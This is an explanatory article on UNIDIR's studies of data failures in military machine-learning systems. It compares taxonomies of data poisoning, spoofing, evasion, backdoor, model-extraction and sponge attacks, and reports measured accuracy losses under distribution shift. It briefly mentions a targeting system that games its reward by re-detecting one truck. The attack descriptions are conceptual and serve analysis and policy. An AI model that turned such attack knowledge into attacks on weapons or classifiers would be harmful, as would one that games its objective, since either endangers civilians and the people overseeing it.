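# UNIDIR research on data poisoning, spoofing and other data vulnerabilities in military autonomy

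## UNIDIR and how military autonomous systems depend on data

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, works on disarmament, arms control and international security. It has studied autonomy in weapons since 2013. Part of that work, most of it from 2019 onwards, examines data problems in military systems that use machine learning. These systems need data at every step, from training to the last sensor reading before a strike, and in war those data are often incomplete, out of date or falsified by an enemy.

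An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action after someone activates it. Much of UNIDIR's research on data also applies to software that only proposes targets to a person, because the data pass through the same steps in both cases until the final decision.

### The institute and who pays for it

UNIDIR originated in a 1978 special session of the UN General Assembly, which recognised the need to strengthen the UN's disarmament machinery, including research. According to UNIDIR (2020), France proposed an institute later that year, and the Assembly established one in 1980 as an autonomous institution within the UN. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting a board of trustees, which reviews the yearly work plan and budget. UNIDIR's listed trustees include a national of each of the five permanent members of the Security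 Council.

The reports' recommendations have no legal force, and have an effect only if a ministry or delegation takes them up. The reports carry a notice that their views are the sole responsibility of the individual authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors.

Because UNIDIR is autonomous within the UN, it also has to raise most of its money elsewhere. According to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025. The UN's regular budget supplied about $786,000, roughly 6 per cent, most of which pays for the posts of the director and the executive officer. Nearly all the rest came from 44 donors. The European Union and Germany gave about $2 million each. Microsoft gave $250,000, more than the United States ($150,000), Russia ($100,000) or China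 ($20,000). Only 7 per cent of donor money was unearmarked.

The sponsors of the data studies form a smaller group:

- Germany sponsored the project behind UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a primer from 2018.
- Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland supported the programme that published Kostopoulos's *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2019).
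- The same four governments and Microsoft sponsored Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021).
- The European Union paid for Deng's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023). The programme's supporters by then were Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft, and these six also supported Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023).

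No permanent member of the Security Council is a named sponsor of these studies, although all five have contributed to the institute every year since 2022. Earmarked money gives donors some influence over which subjects UNIDIR studies. It is harder to tell from outside whether it also affects the findings, but they do not seem slanted in favour of a technology company. Puscas, whose study had Microsoft among its supporters, calls some vulnerabilities of machine-learning systems insurmountable.

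In 2026 UNIDIR was arguing for an exemption from a 20 per cent cut to its funding from the UN's regular budget. Its trustees heard about plans to tie its work more closely to the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs while preserving its research independence (UNIDIR, 2026).

### One drone, from photograph to strike

Puscas describes an armed drone tasked with tracking and engaging a fleet of military vehicles carrying personnel and weapons. Its software evaluates possible targets at high speed and sends alerts to a remote command, where people approve or refuse the strike. If the drone didn't need their approval, it would be an autonomous weapon system. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are typical.

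**Collection.** Before the drone flies, its developers gather aerial images of vehicles. Suppose they collect 50,000, most of them taken in summer over dry farmland. Kostopoulos divides the path of data into creation, collection, organisation and use, and points out that people make choices throughout, so a dataset always reflects those choices. Here, somebody decided where to fly the camera and which footage to keep. Armed forces also tend to have too few good images of the things they care about. Deng presents synthetic data as a partial remedy. In this case, that means artificial images, often made to reproduce the statistical properties of real ones.

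**Labelling.** Annotators then mark each vehicle in each image and assign it a class, such as "military truck", "civilian bus" or "ambulance". The model is trained on these labels as if they were correct. Labelling is dull and expensive, and armed forces do not seem to be good at it. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence personnel in which 32 per cent of civilians but only 13 per cent of active-duty staff said that their agency had systems in place to label data effectively, though the survey covers only one country.

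**Training.** The model is a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, to turn the pixels of an image into a score for each class. Training software measures the error between the scores and the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times over the whole set. If x is an image, y its label and θ the parameters, the goal is to find the θ that makes the average error over all the pairs (x, y) as small as possible. This procedure doesn't check whether y is correct, so if buses are labeled as trucks, the model gets better at classifying buses as trucks.

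Developers test the model by counting its mistakes on labelled images that they kept out of training. If it classifies 97 per cent of them correctly, that figure is a fair estimate of its accuracy on similar images, but at best a guess for others. Engineers and militaries call the whole range of such checks over a system's life TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

The training stage ends when the developers fix the model's parameters. Once the armed forces put the drone into service, everything its sensors and communication links feed it is operational data. To tamper with training data, an attacker needs access to archives, annotators or contractors, while tampering with operational data requires access to the battlefield or the airwaves.

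Data collected during operations can also become training data. Some systems continue learning while in use. More commonly, developers label footage from past missions and train the next version on it, so any scenes an enemy staged for the camera can enter the training data too.

**Sensing.** In flight, the drone receives ordinary video, perhaps infrared images, its position from navigation satellites, and messages from its operators. Kostopoulos lists the physical media that military sensors rely on, including radio waves, sound, heat, light and vibration, and notes that an adversary can falsify data in any of them.

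A classification model gives each vehicle in view a score for each class, for example 0.94 for "military truck", 0.05 for "civilian bus" and 0.01 for "ambulance". The 0.94 is the output of a function fitted to the training images and should not be read as a 94 per cent chance that the vehicle is a military truck. The score can be high even for an object unlike anything in those images. Many classifiers also divide their scores among only the classes they have, so a model with these three classes would have to label a tractor as one of them.

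In the action step, a rule turns scores into behaviour. For example, if the score for "military truck" is above 0.9 and the vehicle is inside the permitted area, the system alerts the operator or, in an autonomous weapon, attacks. The rule depends on the position data as much as on the image, so a system that classifies a vehicle correctly can still carry out an unlawful strike if the position data is wrong.

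### What can go wrong, in the same drone

*Data poisoning* means corrupting training data or labels so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In one of Puscas's scenarios, a third party subtly changes which vehicles in the dataset count as "enemy", and the drone later reports civilian buses as military vehicles.

*Spoofing* means feeding a deployed system false signals or appearances that its software treats as genuine. For example, a ground transmitter can imitate navigation satellites and make a drone miscalculate its position by twenty kilometres, or the drone can report an inflatable truck in a field as a real one.

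In an *evasion attack*, someone alters an input to make a trained model produce a wrong output, without changing the model. For example, a crew might paint a computed pattern on the roof of a military truck so that a classifier labels the truck as a bus.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without enemy action. When the drone trained on dry farmland flies over snow in January, the 97 per cent figure no longer applies.

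In the notation above, poisoning changes the training pairs (x, y) before θ is fixed. Spoofing and evasion leave θ unchanged and alter the x that the system receives during a mission. Under distribution shift, x comes from conditions that differ from those in the training data. These cases overlap in practice, and UNIDIR's papers do not all distinguish them in the same way.

Holland Michel calls the resulting failures *known unknowns*, meaning that they are sure to occur in some form, but nobody can foresee the form. Holland Michel argues that an autonomous system performs as desired only if it collects data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used in its development and testing. War makes each of these requirements harder to meet, so some failures will occur, and the possible combinations of circumstances are too many to list in advance. In the press release for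 the report, UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel saying that autonomous systems are unique in that their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" may be too strong, since UNIDIR's own 2016 paper on accidents grants that any complex and hazardous technology can do harm that its designers never intended. That paper makes the more modest claim that autonomous weapons may behave unpredictably in ways that are hard to prevent.

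*Predictability* is how well people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects, and *understandability* is how well they can grasp why it behaves as it does. A system can have one without the other. For example, an operator may know from experience that the drone confuses buses with trucks at dusk but not know why.

*Trust calibration* means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation justifies, which for this drone would mean relying on it more in July than in January. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. At the end of Puscas's poisoning scenario, the operation is moving fast and the confidence score is high, and the human operators, who have been in the loop throughout, show this bias when they approve strikes on the buses.

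### The studies and their audience

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is where states discuss what rules these weapons need. It works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and makes its recommendations by consensus. UNIDIR wrote for the group to give delegates without technical training a common basis for discussion. It also did so because the international debate, as Kostopoulos observed, had dealt much more with algorithms than with data.

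By 2021 UNIDIR had produced 15 in-depth studies on autonomous weapons and published a guide matching them to the group's agenda. UNIDIR presented its *Known Unknowns* at a side event to the group's meetings. Deng cites March 2023 proposals from Pakistan and the State of Palestine as examples of concern that autonomous weapons would cause unintended harm because they lacked suitable training data. Deng also found that the group had not yet begun to examine synthetic data.

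Puscas interviewed seven experts and took the technical cases from experiments published by others. Kostopoulos wrote a short primer for non-technical readers and warned that it could only be a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The studies include no laboratory work of their own, so their value depends a good deal on how well the experimental results they rely on still apply.

Since 2023 the emphasis of the research has moved from explaining the failures towards governing the data. *Bytes and Battles*, by Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, also of UNIDIR, looks to civilian data governance for lessons for armed forces. It was published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* programme also lists a 2026 report by Afina on consultations with states in five regions, which covers military AI as a whole. The table lists the main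 studies and gives UNIDIR as the author where the institute's own guides name no individual.

| Year | Author | Study | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | UNIDIR | *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* | How might autonomous weapons do harm that nobody intended, and is teaming them with people enough to prevent it? |
| 2017 | UNIDIR | *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* | What new weaknesses appear when cyber operations and autonomous physical weapons interact? |
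| 2018 | UNIDIR | *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* | What kinds of bias occur in algorithms, and which matter for autonomous weapons? |
| 2019 | Kostopoulos | *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* | Where between creation and use can error or attack enter military data? |
| 2020 | Holland Michel | *The Black Box, Unlocked* | What does it mean for military AI to be predictable and understandable, and how much of each is enough? |
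| 2021 | Holland Michel | *Known Unknowns* | How do data problems cause failures that nobody can foresee, and what follows for law and operations? |
| 2023 | Puscas | *AI and International Security* | Which risks of AI could lead to conflict between states, as groundwork for confidence-building measures (voluntary steps, such as notification, that reduce mistrust)? |
| 2023 | Deng | *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* | Can artificial data make up for missing military data, and at what risk? |
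| 2024 | Afina and Grand-Clément | *Bytes and Battles* | How should states govern the data behind military AI? |
| 2026 | Afina | *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* | What do states in different regions want from the responsible use of military AI? |

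## How UNIDIR's reports classify data failures and attacks

UNIDIR published at least three classifications of data problems between 2019 and 2023, and they categorize some common events differently. For example, Kostopoulos treats a stop sign with stickers on it as data poisoning, while Puscas treats it as an evasion attack. The distinction matters to armed forces because poisoning and evasion mostly require different countermeasures.

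### What each classification sorts by

Kostopoulos examines where things can go wrong as data is created, collected, organised and used. Honest mistakes can occur at any stage, but most of the examples come from organisation, when people decide how to arrange and weigh the data they have collected. For example, an analyst might hear that a certain air manoeuvre is a form of deception and write that into an algorithm, although pilots do not always fly it to deceive.

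Deliberate attacks have a list of their own:

- Data poisoning means omitting, replacing or adding data in order to corrupt a model or algorithm. It can happen at collection, when an enemy deceives a sensor or a person gathering data. It can happen in training, when an intruder changes stored datasets, or in classification, when the intruder changes labels or other set values.
- Denial of data keeps legitimate users from getting the data they need. An enemy can jam a sensor, or feed it meaningless signals, which Kostopoulos calls noise.
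- Espionage is the theft of training data and classifiers, which helps an enemy anticipate how a weapon will react.

Kostopoulos's idea of poisoning is very broad. One example under classification is an intruder who changes the heat threshold at which a system fires. In the drone described earlier, this would change the rule that turns scores into action but leave the training set and the model unchanged.

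Holland Michel's 2021 classification sorts problems by what is wrong with the data, regardless of the cause. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists four common issues: data can be incomplete, of low quality, or incorrect or false, and the data a system meets in deployment can differ from those used to develop it. If cloud hides half of a convoy from a drone, the drone's data are incomplete. Blurred video is low-quality data, an inflatable truck produces false data, and snow makes the scene differ from training images taken in summer. The categories overlap, since fog both degrades a picture and makes it unlike the training set. They also only loosely match Holland Michel's four requirements for data (complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with development), since a sharp, accurate image of the wrong road is irrelevant but not low-quality.

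Puscas classifies failures mainly by whether anyone intended them. Safety failures are unintended and come from how developers build and train a system, while security failures come from attacks. Another group of risks, including automation bias, arises when people work with the system. Puscas based this structure partly on a security taxonomy for commercial space missions, and acknowledges that the boundaries between categories are not always clear.

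The safety side covers brittleness, where a system works well only within narrow conditions, and specification problems, where it pursues something its designers didn't intend. Puscas imagines a target-recognition system that is rewarded for each military truck it detects, so it circles a small area and detects the same truck repeatedly. The data in this example may be good. Puscas also reproduces a list of unintended failures that includes distribution shift, "common corruption" (ordinary damage to data) and "natural adversarial examples", which are inputs that fool a model although nobody tampered with them.

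For attacks, Puscas uses the standard division in computer security:

- Confidentiality attacks extract hidden information about a model or its training data.
- Integrity attacks make the system produce wrong results. Data poisoning and evasion are both in this class.
- Availability attacks slow the system down or stop it.

Outside UNIDIR, the most useful comparison is with the reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has nearly the same three goals, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, and adds a class for supply-chain attacks. It also classifies attacks by the type of AI system targeted, whether they happen in training or after deployment, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. It treats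 predictive systems, such as the drone's classifier, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots.

Their scope is narrower than UNIDIR's in that they leave out design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. They also exclude ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding computers, which other taxonomies cover.

### The same event in four classifications

The table compares where each event fits in each work's classification. The entries for Holland Michel are inferred from the names of the four issues, which Spazian and colleagues list without examples. "No class" means that no category in the work clearly fits.

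| Event | Kostopoulos (2019) | Holland Michel (2021) | Puscas (2023) | Vassilev and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign | Poisoning at collection | Incorrect or false data | Integrity: evasion | Integrity: evasion |
| An intruder changes labels in the training set | Poisoning of classification | Incorrect or false data | Integrity: data poisoning | Integrity or availability: data poisoning |
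| False satellite signals shift a drone's position | Denial of data (noise) or poisoning at collection | Incorrect or false data | No class | No class |
| Jamming cuts off a sensor | Denial of data (jamming) | Incomplete data | No class | No class |
| Crafted inputs overload the processor | No class | No class | Availability: sponge attack | Availability: energy-latency attack |
| An outsider copies a model by querying it | Espionage, if read broadly | No class | Confidentiality: model extraction | Privacy: model extraction |
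| Snow covers ground that was dry in the training images | No class | Discrepancy between development and deployment | Safety: distribution shift | Outside the scope |
| A tired annotator labels buses as trucks | Error in organisation | Incorrect or false data | Safety: poor handling of data | Outside the scope |

The stop sign's category in the 2021 classification is somewhat uncertain. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about Holland Michel's report, gives a speed-limit sign altered with tape as an example of false or misleading data, so "incorrect or false data" is the most likely category. But the camera records the stop sign correctly, stickers included. The sign no longer looks like the signs in the training set, so one could equally well call this a discrepancy between development and deployment.

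False satellite signals are hard to place in Kostopoulos's classification. The primer mentions spoofing under noise, as a way of producing essentially meaningless data that confuse the software. That describes a transmitter that fills a radar screen with random echoes, but not one that moves a drone's apparent position by twenty kilometres, which requires signals the receiver can interpret. Kostopoulos also says that poisoning at collection can take place in a radio wave, so the same transmitter could be classed under noise or poisoning, depending on what it sends.

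The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no obvious place for satellite-navigation spoofing, because it covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and a satellite receiver normally calculates its position from the timing of signals without machine learning. The taxonomy does include radar, infrared and laser-scanner images among the data that attackers can manipulate.

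Evasion is also defined inconsistently. Puscas describes evasion attacks as changes too subtle for a human observer to notice, but gives paint and stickers on traffic signs as examples. One of Puscas's military scenarios involves military insignia painted on civilian buses, which anyone can see. Vassilev and colleagues say only that the change is often minimal. They also cite a case that suggests how real attackers behave. Apruzzese and others identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing adversarial patterns. A military test that admitted only invisible changes would miss these simpler methods, which an enemy in a hurry will probably try first.

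### Why poisoning and evasion need different responses

Suppose the drone reports a military truck as a civilian bus. If the cause is poisoning, the fault is in the model, and every drone with the same model has it. The fault will remain until the developers find and remove the corrupted examples and retrain the model. Prevention means controlling who can change the archive of training images and recording where each image came from.

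If the truck's crew instead painted a pattern on its roof, the model is unchanged, and the drone may well classify the next truck correctly. Searching the archive would find nothing, and retraining on the same images would leave the weakness in place. Sensors that paint can't easily fool would help, as would a cross-check, for example between the video and an infrared image. A staff officer who followed Kostopoulos and called both cases poisoning could send the engineers to search the archive when the paint caused the error.

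The countermeasures overlap somewhat. Retraining can also help against evasion if developers generate altered images, label them correctly and add them to the training set. Puscas says this method, adversarial training, can make a model more robust against the selected attack, but warns that a model fitted closely to one attack may be less robust against others. Vassilev and colleagues name it among the most promising defences. The others are randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction over many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which tries to prove that small changes cannot alter the result. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks.

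Checking one kind of data against another does not guarantee protection either. Vassilev and colleagues found that some researchers had reported more resilience in models that combine several kinds of data, most often images and text, while others had successfully attacked all the kinds at once.

Puscas's report blurs the line between evasion and poisoning in two places. One is the passage on evasion, where Puscas writes that after an attack that puts stickers on a stop sign, the system "would learn" to interpret the altered sign as a yield sign. An ordinary evasion attack doesn't change the system's parameters, so the system learns nothing and should read the sign correctly again if someone peels off the stickers.

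The other place is the scenario of the strikes on civilian buses. The third party's change to the labels in the dataset is poisoning, but Puscas's footnote describes it as a digital alteration of the inputs, which is evasion. The scenario also doesn't mention any training after the change, and without it, altered labels would not affect a finished model. The third party might instead have changed the deployed software to display the class "bus" as "enemy vehicle". That would be ordinary software sabotage, which neither retraining nor better cameras would fix.

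"Learn" is the correct word for some systems, such as the detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector will later miss the real attack. A military system that learned from its own missions would have the same weakness. For example, its footage of a painted truck would record an evasion attack. That footage would poison the next version of the model if annotators labelled the truck "civilian bus", but would make that version harder to fool if they labelled it "military truck".

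In a backdoor attack, someone corrupts training data so that the model reacts to a particular mark, and later places that mark in front of the sensor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and operational data. Securing the stored training data or using good sensors therefore protects against only part of the attack.

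### Stolen models, jamming and overloaded processors

Puscas also lists confidentiality attacks, which don't require making a system misclassify anything. The most serious of these for a weapon is probably model extraction. The attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses these pairs to build a close copy. Puscas reports that the best methods can recover a model almost perfectly and work best when the attacker already knows something about it.

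Vassilev and colleagues are more reserved. They cite Jagielski and others, who concluded that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. These results seem to concern the general case, since Vassilev and colleagues also describe several methods that have worked on particular models. In one, researchers recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

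Querying a weapon is harder than querying a commercial online service, because an enemy cannot normally send pictures to a drone in flight and read its scores. A captured drone, or a contractor's badly protected test server, would make this much easier.

Once attackers have a copy, they can use it to prepare other attacks. They can test thousands of roof patterns on their own computers and paint only the one that works. Kostopoulos makes a similar point about stolen training data, from which an enemy can learn how the algorithm will react and which part of the data chain to attack. But secrecy does not fully protect a model, because an attack designed on one model often works on another, so an enemy can train a substitute and design the pattern on that. Vassilev and colleagues report that when attackers can query the real model, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade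 it.

Other confidentiality attacks reveal the training data:

- Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set. For the drone, this could reveal that its owner had photographed a certain site.
- Model inversion reconstructs a typical example of a class, such as the model's idea of a "military truck".
- Property inference, which Vassilev and colleagues include and Puscas does not, estimates a general fact about the training set. An enemy who learned that almost all the images came from summer would know when to move the convoy.

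Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any single record, protects against membership inference and record reconstruction. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it does not guarantee protection against model extraction, and attempts to use it against property inference have had negative results.

The classifications differ most on availability. Puscas gives the example of sponge attacks, in which specially made inputs cause a neural network to use far more energy and time than usual. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and note that the attacker only needs to be able to send inputs. If such an attack slows the drone's processor from a tenth of a second per image to three seconds, the drone may still classify the convoy correctly, but the convoy will have moved by then.

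Jamming also leaves a system without a timely answer, but it does so by keeping data from reaching the processor. A time limit for each image would contain a sponge attack, and a second means of navigation helps if someone jams the satellite signals, but neither defence works against the other problem. Only Kostopoulos gives jamming a class. Puscas mentions it in a scenario where a drone navigates by camera as a precaution against jamming and spoofing, but not under availability. The omission is understandable in a taxonomy of attacks on AI, since jamming needs no knowledge of machine learning, but it's a serious gap for an armed force planning against likely threats.

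### Which distinctions a state needs in a requirement

A ministry writing a requirement, such as a purchase contract clause, can do without many of the finer classes. For example, whether an attacker can change the labels of training images or only the images themselves matters to test engineers, who can decide how to cover both. But other distinctions change what the supplier has to deliver.

The most important distinction is between interference in training and interference in operation, because different people have to prevent them. The supplier and its contractors control the training data, while the armed forces control where the drone flies and which sensors it carries. The contract also has to state whether footage from missions will go into later training, since both sides would then share responsibility for the same data. Kostopoulos's broad use of "poisoning" is unsuitable here.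 The definitions that Vassilev and colleagues give are much better, though military readers may misread "testing data", which includes the inputs a deployed model receives as well as the images developers keep back for a trial.

A requirement also needs to specify what the attacker can do and know. "The classifier shall resist evasion" is untestable because it specifies neither. A usable version would specify that the testers know the model's parameters and its defences, that they may paint vehicles but not touch the video link, and that the share of trucks classified as buses must stay below a given figure. Testers need to know the defences because attacks can be tailored to them. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and others got past 13 published defences this way.

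The division into integrity, availability and confidentiality is useful mainly because each needs a different measurement. Integrity failures appear as wrong classifications, availability failures as delay, and confidentiality failures as leaked information. Puscas puts data poisoning under integrity and describes its aim as making a model less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues separate poisoning that damages a model's overall performance, which they count as an attack on availability, from poisoning that changes its response to a few chosen targets. General damage usually shows up in the standard performance figures, but tests of overall accuracy can miss targeted changes. A drone that reliably misclassifies one type of ambulance could still score 97 per cent and pass.

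Puscas classifies data problems mainly by intent, which matters for designing tests. Random samples from the expected conditions are a fair test for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker will look for the worst case. Intent is less useful in a rule about how the weapon must behave. When satellite and camera data give different positions, neither the software nor the operator can tell at once whether the cause is an enemy transmitter or a broken antenna, and the system should hold fire in either case. Holland Michel's four issues are a better starting point for such rules because they describe the state of the data without specifying the cause. A system can often detect missing or blurred data, but good false data are harder to detect because they look normal.

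No single classification covers everything a requirement should include. A contract that cited only the NIST taxonomy would have precise terms for poisoning, evasion and model extraction, but nothing on distribution shift, jamming or false satellite signals. The contract should also name the edition, because NIST plans to revise the taxonomy as attacks develop. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition has also carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index of attacks begins.

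## Failures from incomplete data and distribution shift

Missing or unfamiliar data can make a system fail without enemy interference. Such failures are central to Holland Michel's 2021 argument about known unknowns. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on radar, infrared and ordinary aerial images mostly support the argument, although the failures are more predictable than the word "unforeseeable" suggests.

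### The known-unknowns argument

The argument is that war is more varied than any sample of it, so field results differ from test results, some failures in untested conditions are certain, and nobody can describe all of those failures beforehand.

War is more varied than a dataset, but a list of the differences is not much use until someone has measured which ones change the error rate. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a large set of radar images of vehicles, tested recognition models after changes in radar band, polarisation, viewing angle and surroundings. Two of the models performed very well with new bands and polarisations, but no method performed well with new surroundings or large changes of angle.

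Simple arithmetic shows why field results depart from test results. Let p be the share of vehicles that the drone sees in a given condition, and e its error rate in that condition. The overall error E is the sum over all conditions:

E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Suppose the drone misclassifies 2 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 20 per cent in smoke. Its developers tested it mostly in clear air, but half of its missions take place in smoke.

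| Condition | Error rate | Share of test | Adds to test error | Share of field use | Adds to field error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 50% | 1% |
| Smoke | 20% | 5% | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Total | | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 11% |

The overall error almost quadruples, although the model and its error rate in each condition stay the same. A drone tested in more smoke than it meets in the war would perform better in the field than in the test. In practice the field is usually harder, because people collect most of their images in easy conditions and an enemy who knows that smoke helps them will use it.

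Planners who know both error rates can recalculate the total for any mix, but they rarely know the mix. IDA, a US defence research institute, concluded that statistical sampling of an autonomous system's environments and missions will not work, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown even without an adversary.

An unsampled condition is a worse problem because it has no error rate to enter in the formula. Suppose that clear air and smoke each make up 45 per cent of field use, and blowing snow, which appears in none of the test images, makes up the other 10 per cent. The tested conditions contribute 9.9 percentage points to the total error rate, and snow adds between 0 and 10. The total therefore lies between 9.9 and 19.9 per cent, a range that planners can calculate only if they have anticipated snow. More testing in clear air and smoke will not narrow it.

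Gaps in benchmark data are common. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes at least three benchmarks for tracking drones from the ground that contain no bad weather, so a detector's score on them does not measure its error in fog.

The claim that failures are certain holds for large numbers of missions, but not for any single one. If untested conditions cause a failure in one mission in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 independent missions is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real failures would probably come in clusters, because drones running the same model would meet the same conditions, such as snow. An armed force can reduce the risk by using a system only in familiar places. Deng gives the example of the Guardium, an Israeli ground vehicle that operates autonomously only at the border with Gaza, which is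 well mapped and relatively static.

The last step of the argument is the most open to objection, because it is more convincing about the details of failures than about their general kinds. Engineers can easily foresee smoke, snow and night, but it is much harder to foresee how badly a particular system will perform in them, or which odd scene will fool it. Popular Science illustrates the difference with two errors. If tests reveal that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. If no test has ever shown an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for people, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting, which also makes it hard to say who is responsible.

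### UNIDIR's examples

Puscas illustrates brittleness with a model trained on thousands of pictures of ships that may still miss a ship in bad weather. A brittle system can perform very well within its limits, so a demonstration that stays within them will not reveal the brittleness.

According to Popular Science, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm in October 2020 and boasted that it could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. The magazine doesn't give an error rate or a cause. If the algorithm was trained only on vehicles, it may have had no suitable category for a person or a tree. A single video can't show how often such errors happened, but the company presumably chose its footage with some care and still missed this one.

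Puscas describes how a navigation error might start a crisis when a state sends a surveillance drone to track movement along a highly contested border. The drone's developers trained its vision-based navigation algorithm on the drone's own footage and on simulated trips, and added it to satellite navigation as a precaution against jamming and spoofing. Over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, the vision system fails, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour could mistake this for a provocation or an attack and immediately respond with force.

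The scenario doesn't explain why satellite navigation failed to correct the error. Someone may have been jamming it, or the software may have given more weight to the camera. If both systems were working, a rule that turns the drone back when they disagree would have prevented the incursion. If only the camera was left, there would have been no second position to compare, and a virtual fence along the border would have relied on the same wrong position. Spazian and colleagues cite an earlier UNIDIR study's point that safeguards can introduce new risks, which fits this case because the developers added the camera as a safeguard and it led the drone across the border.

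Real armed forces have overestimated their systems, too. The news article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that a US Air Force targeting algorithm's true success rate was closer to 25 per cent. It also says that makers of self-driving cars can get pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from many angles much more easily than the military can get pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles.

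### Measured losses in radar, camera and infrared images

The most detailed recent figures come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle, using ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on other images from these scenes, but 22.8 per cent of the time on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Guessing would give 2.5 per cent.

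To find the cause, Shaya trained more networks on altered images. Networks given only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, identified the correct vehicle in 75.6 per cent of images from the training scenes but only 6.9 per cent from the new ones. Networks given only the vehicle reached 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, 8 points better than with the whole image. So the original network had partly learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, which caused errors in the new scenes. Puscas describes the same kind of error in a ground vehicle that learns to associate trees with warehouses because they often appear together in the data it learned from. But the background explains only part of the loss, since the accuracy of the vehicle-only networks also fell sharply from 94.7 per cent in the training scenes.

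The background also affects results on MSTAR, a much older public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. MSTAR has been the main benchmark in this field for more than 25 years, and modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. Shaya's network still scored 73.3 per cent when the middle of each image was blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A score of 99 per cent on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a contractor's system recognises tanks.

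Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looks down. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate on other images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how well detectors find people in aerial search-and-rescue images from ordinary cameras. They altered two datasets to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, at three levels of severity. They then ran three detectors, having fixed each one's confidence threshold on clear images, as an operator would before a mission. Rain reduced recall (the share of people found) by at most 11 per cent on one of the datasets. At the darkest setting, which corresponds to a dim dusk rather than night, recall was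 zero for all three detectors on both datasets. Lower thresholds would not have helped, because the result also held on a measure that doesn't depend on them. In 300 real night images from drones, only 2 of 759 people were detected.

Their comparison of smoke and dust is good evidence for Holland Michel's last step. At the highest severity, both reduced image contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector still found 39 per cent of the people in smoke and only 6 per cent in dust. Someone who knew that dust was coming, and how much it would reduce contrast, could still have badly misjudged the detector's error rate.

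These failures also give the operator no warning. An operator can notice a misplaced box, but when the detector misses a person, the output looks the same as if nobody were there. Holland Michel described a military scenario to Popular Science in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area is very unlikely to contain civilians, and soldiers in a fast-moving situation act on the report without time to check it.

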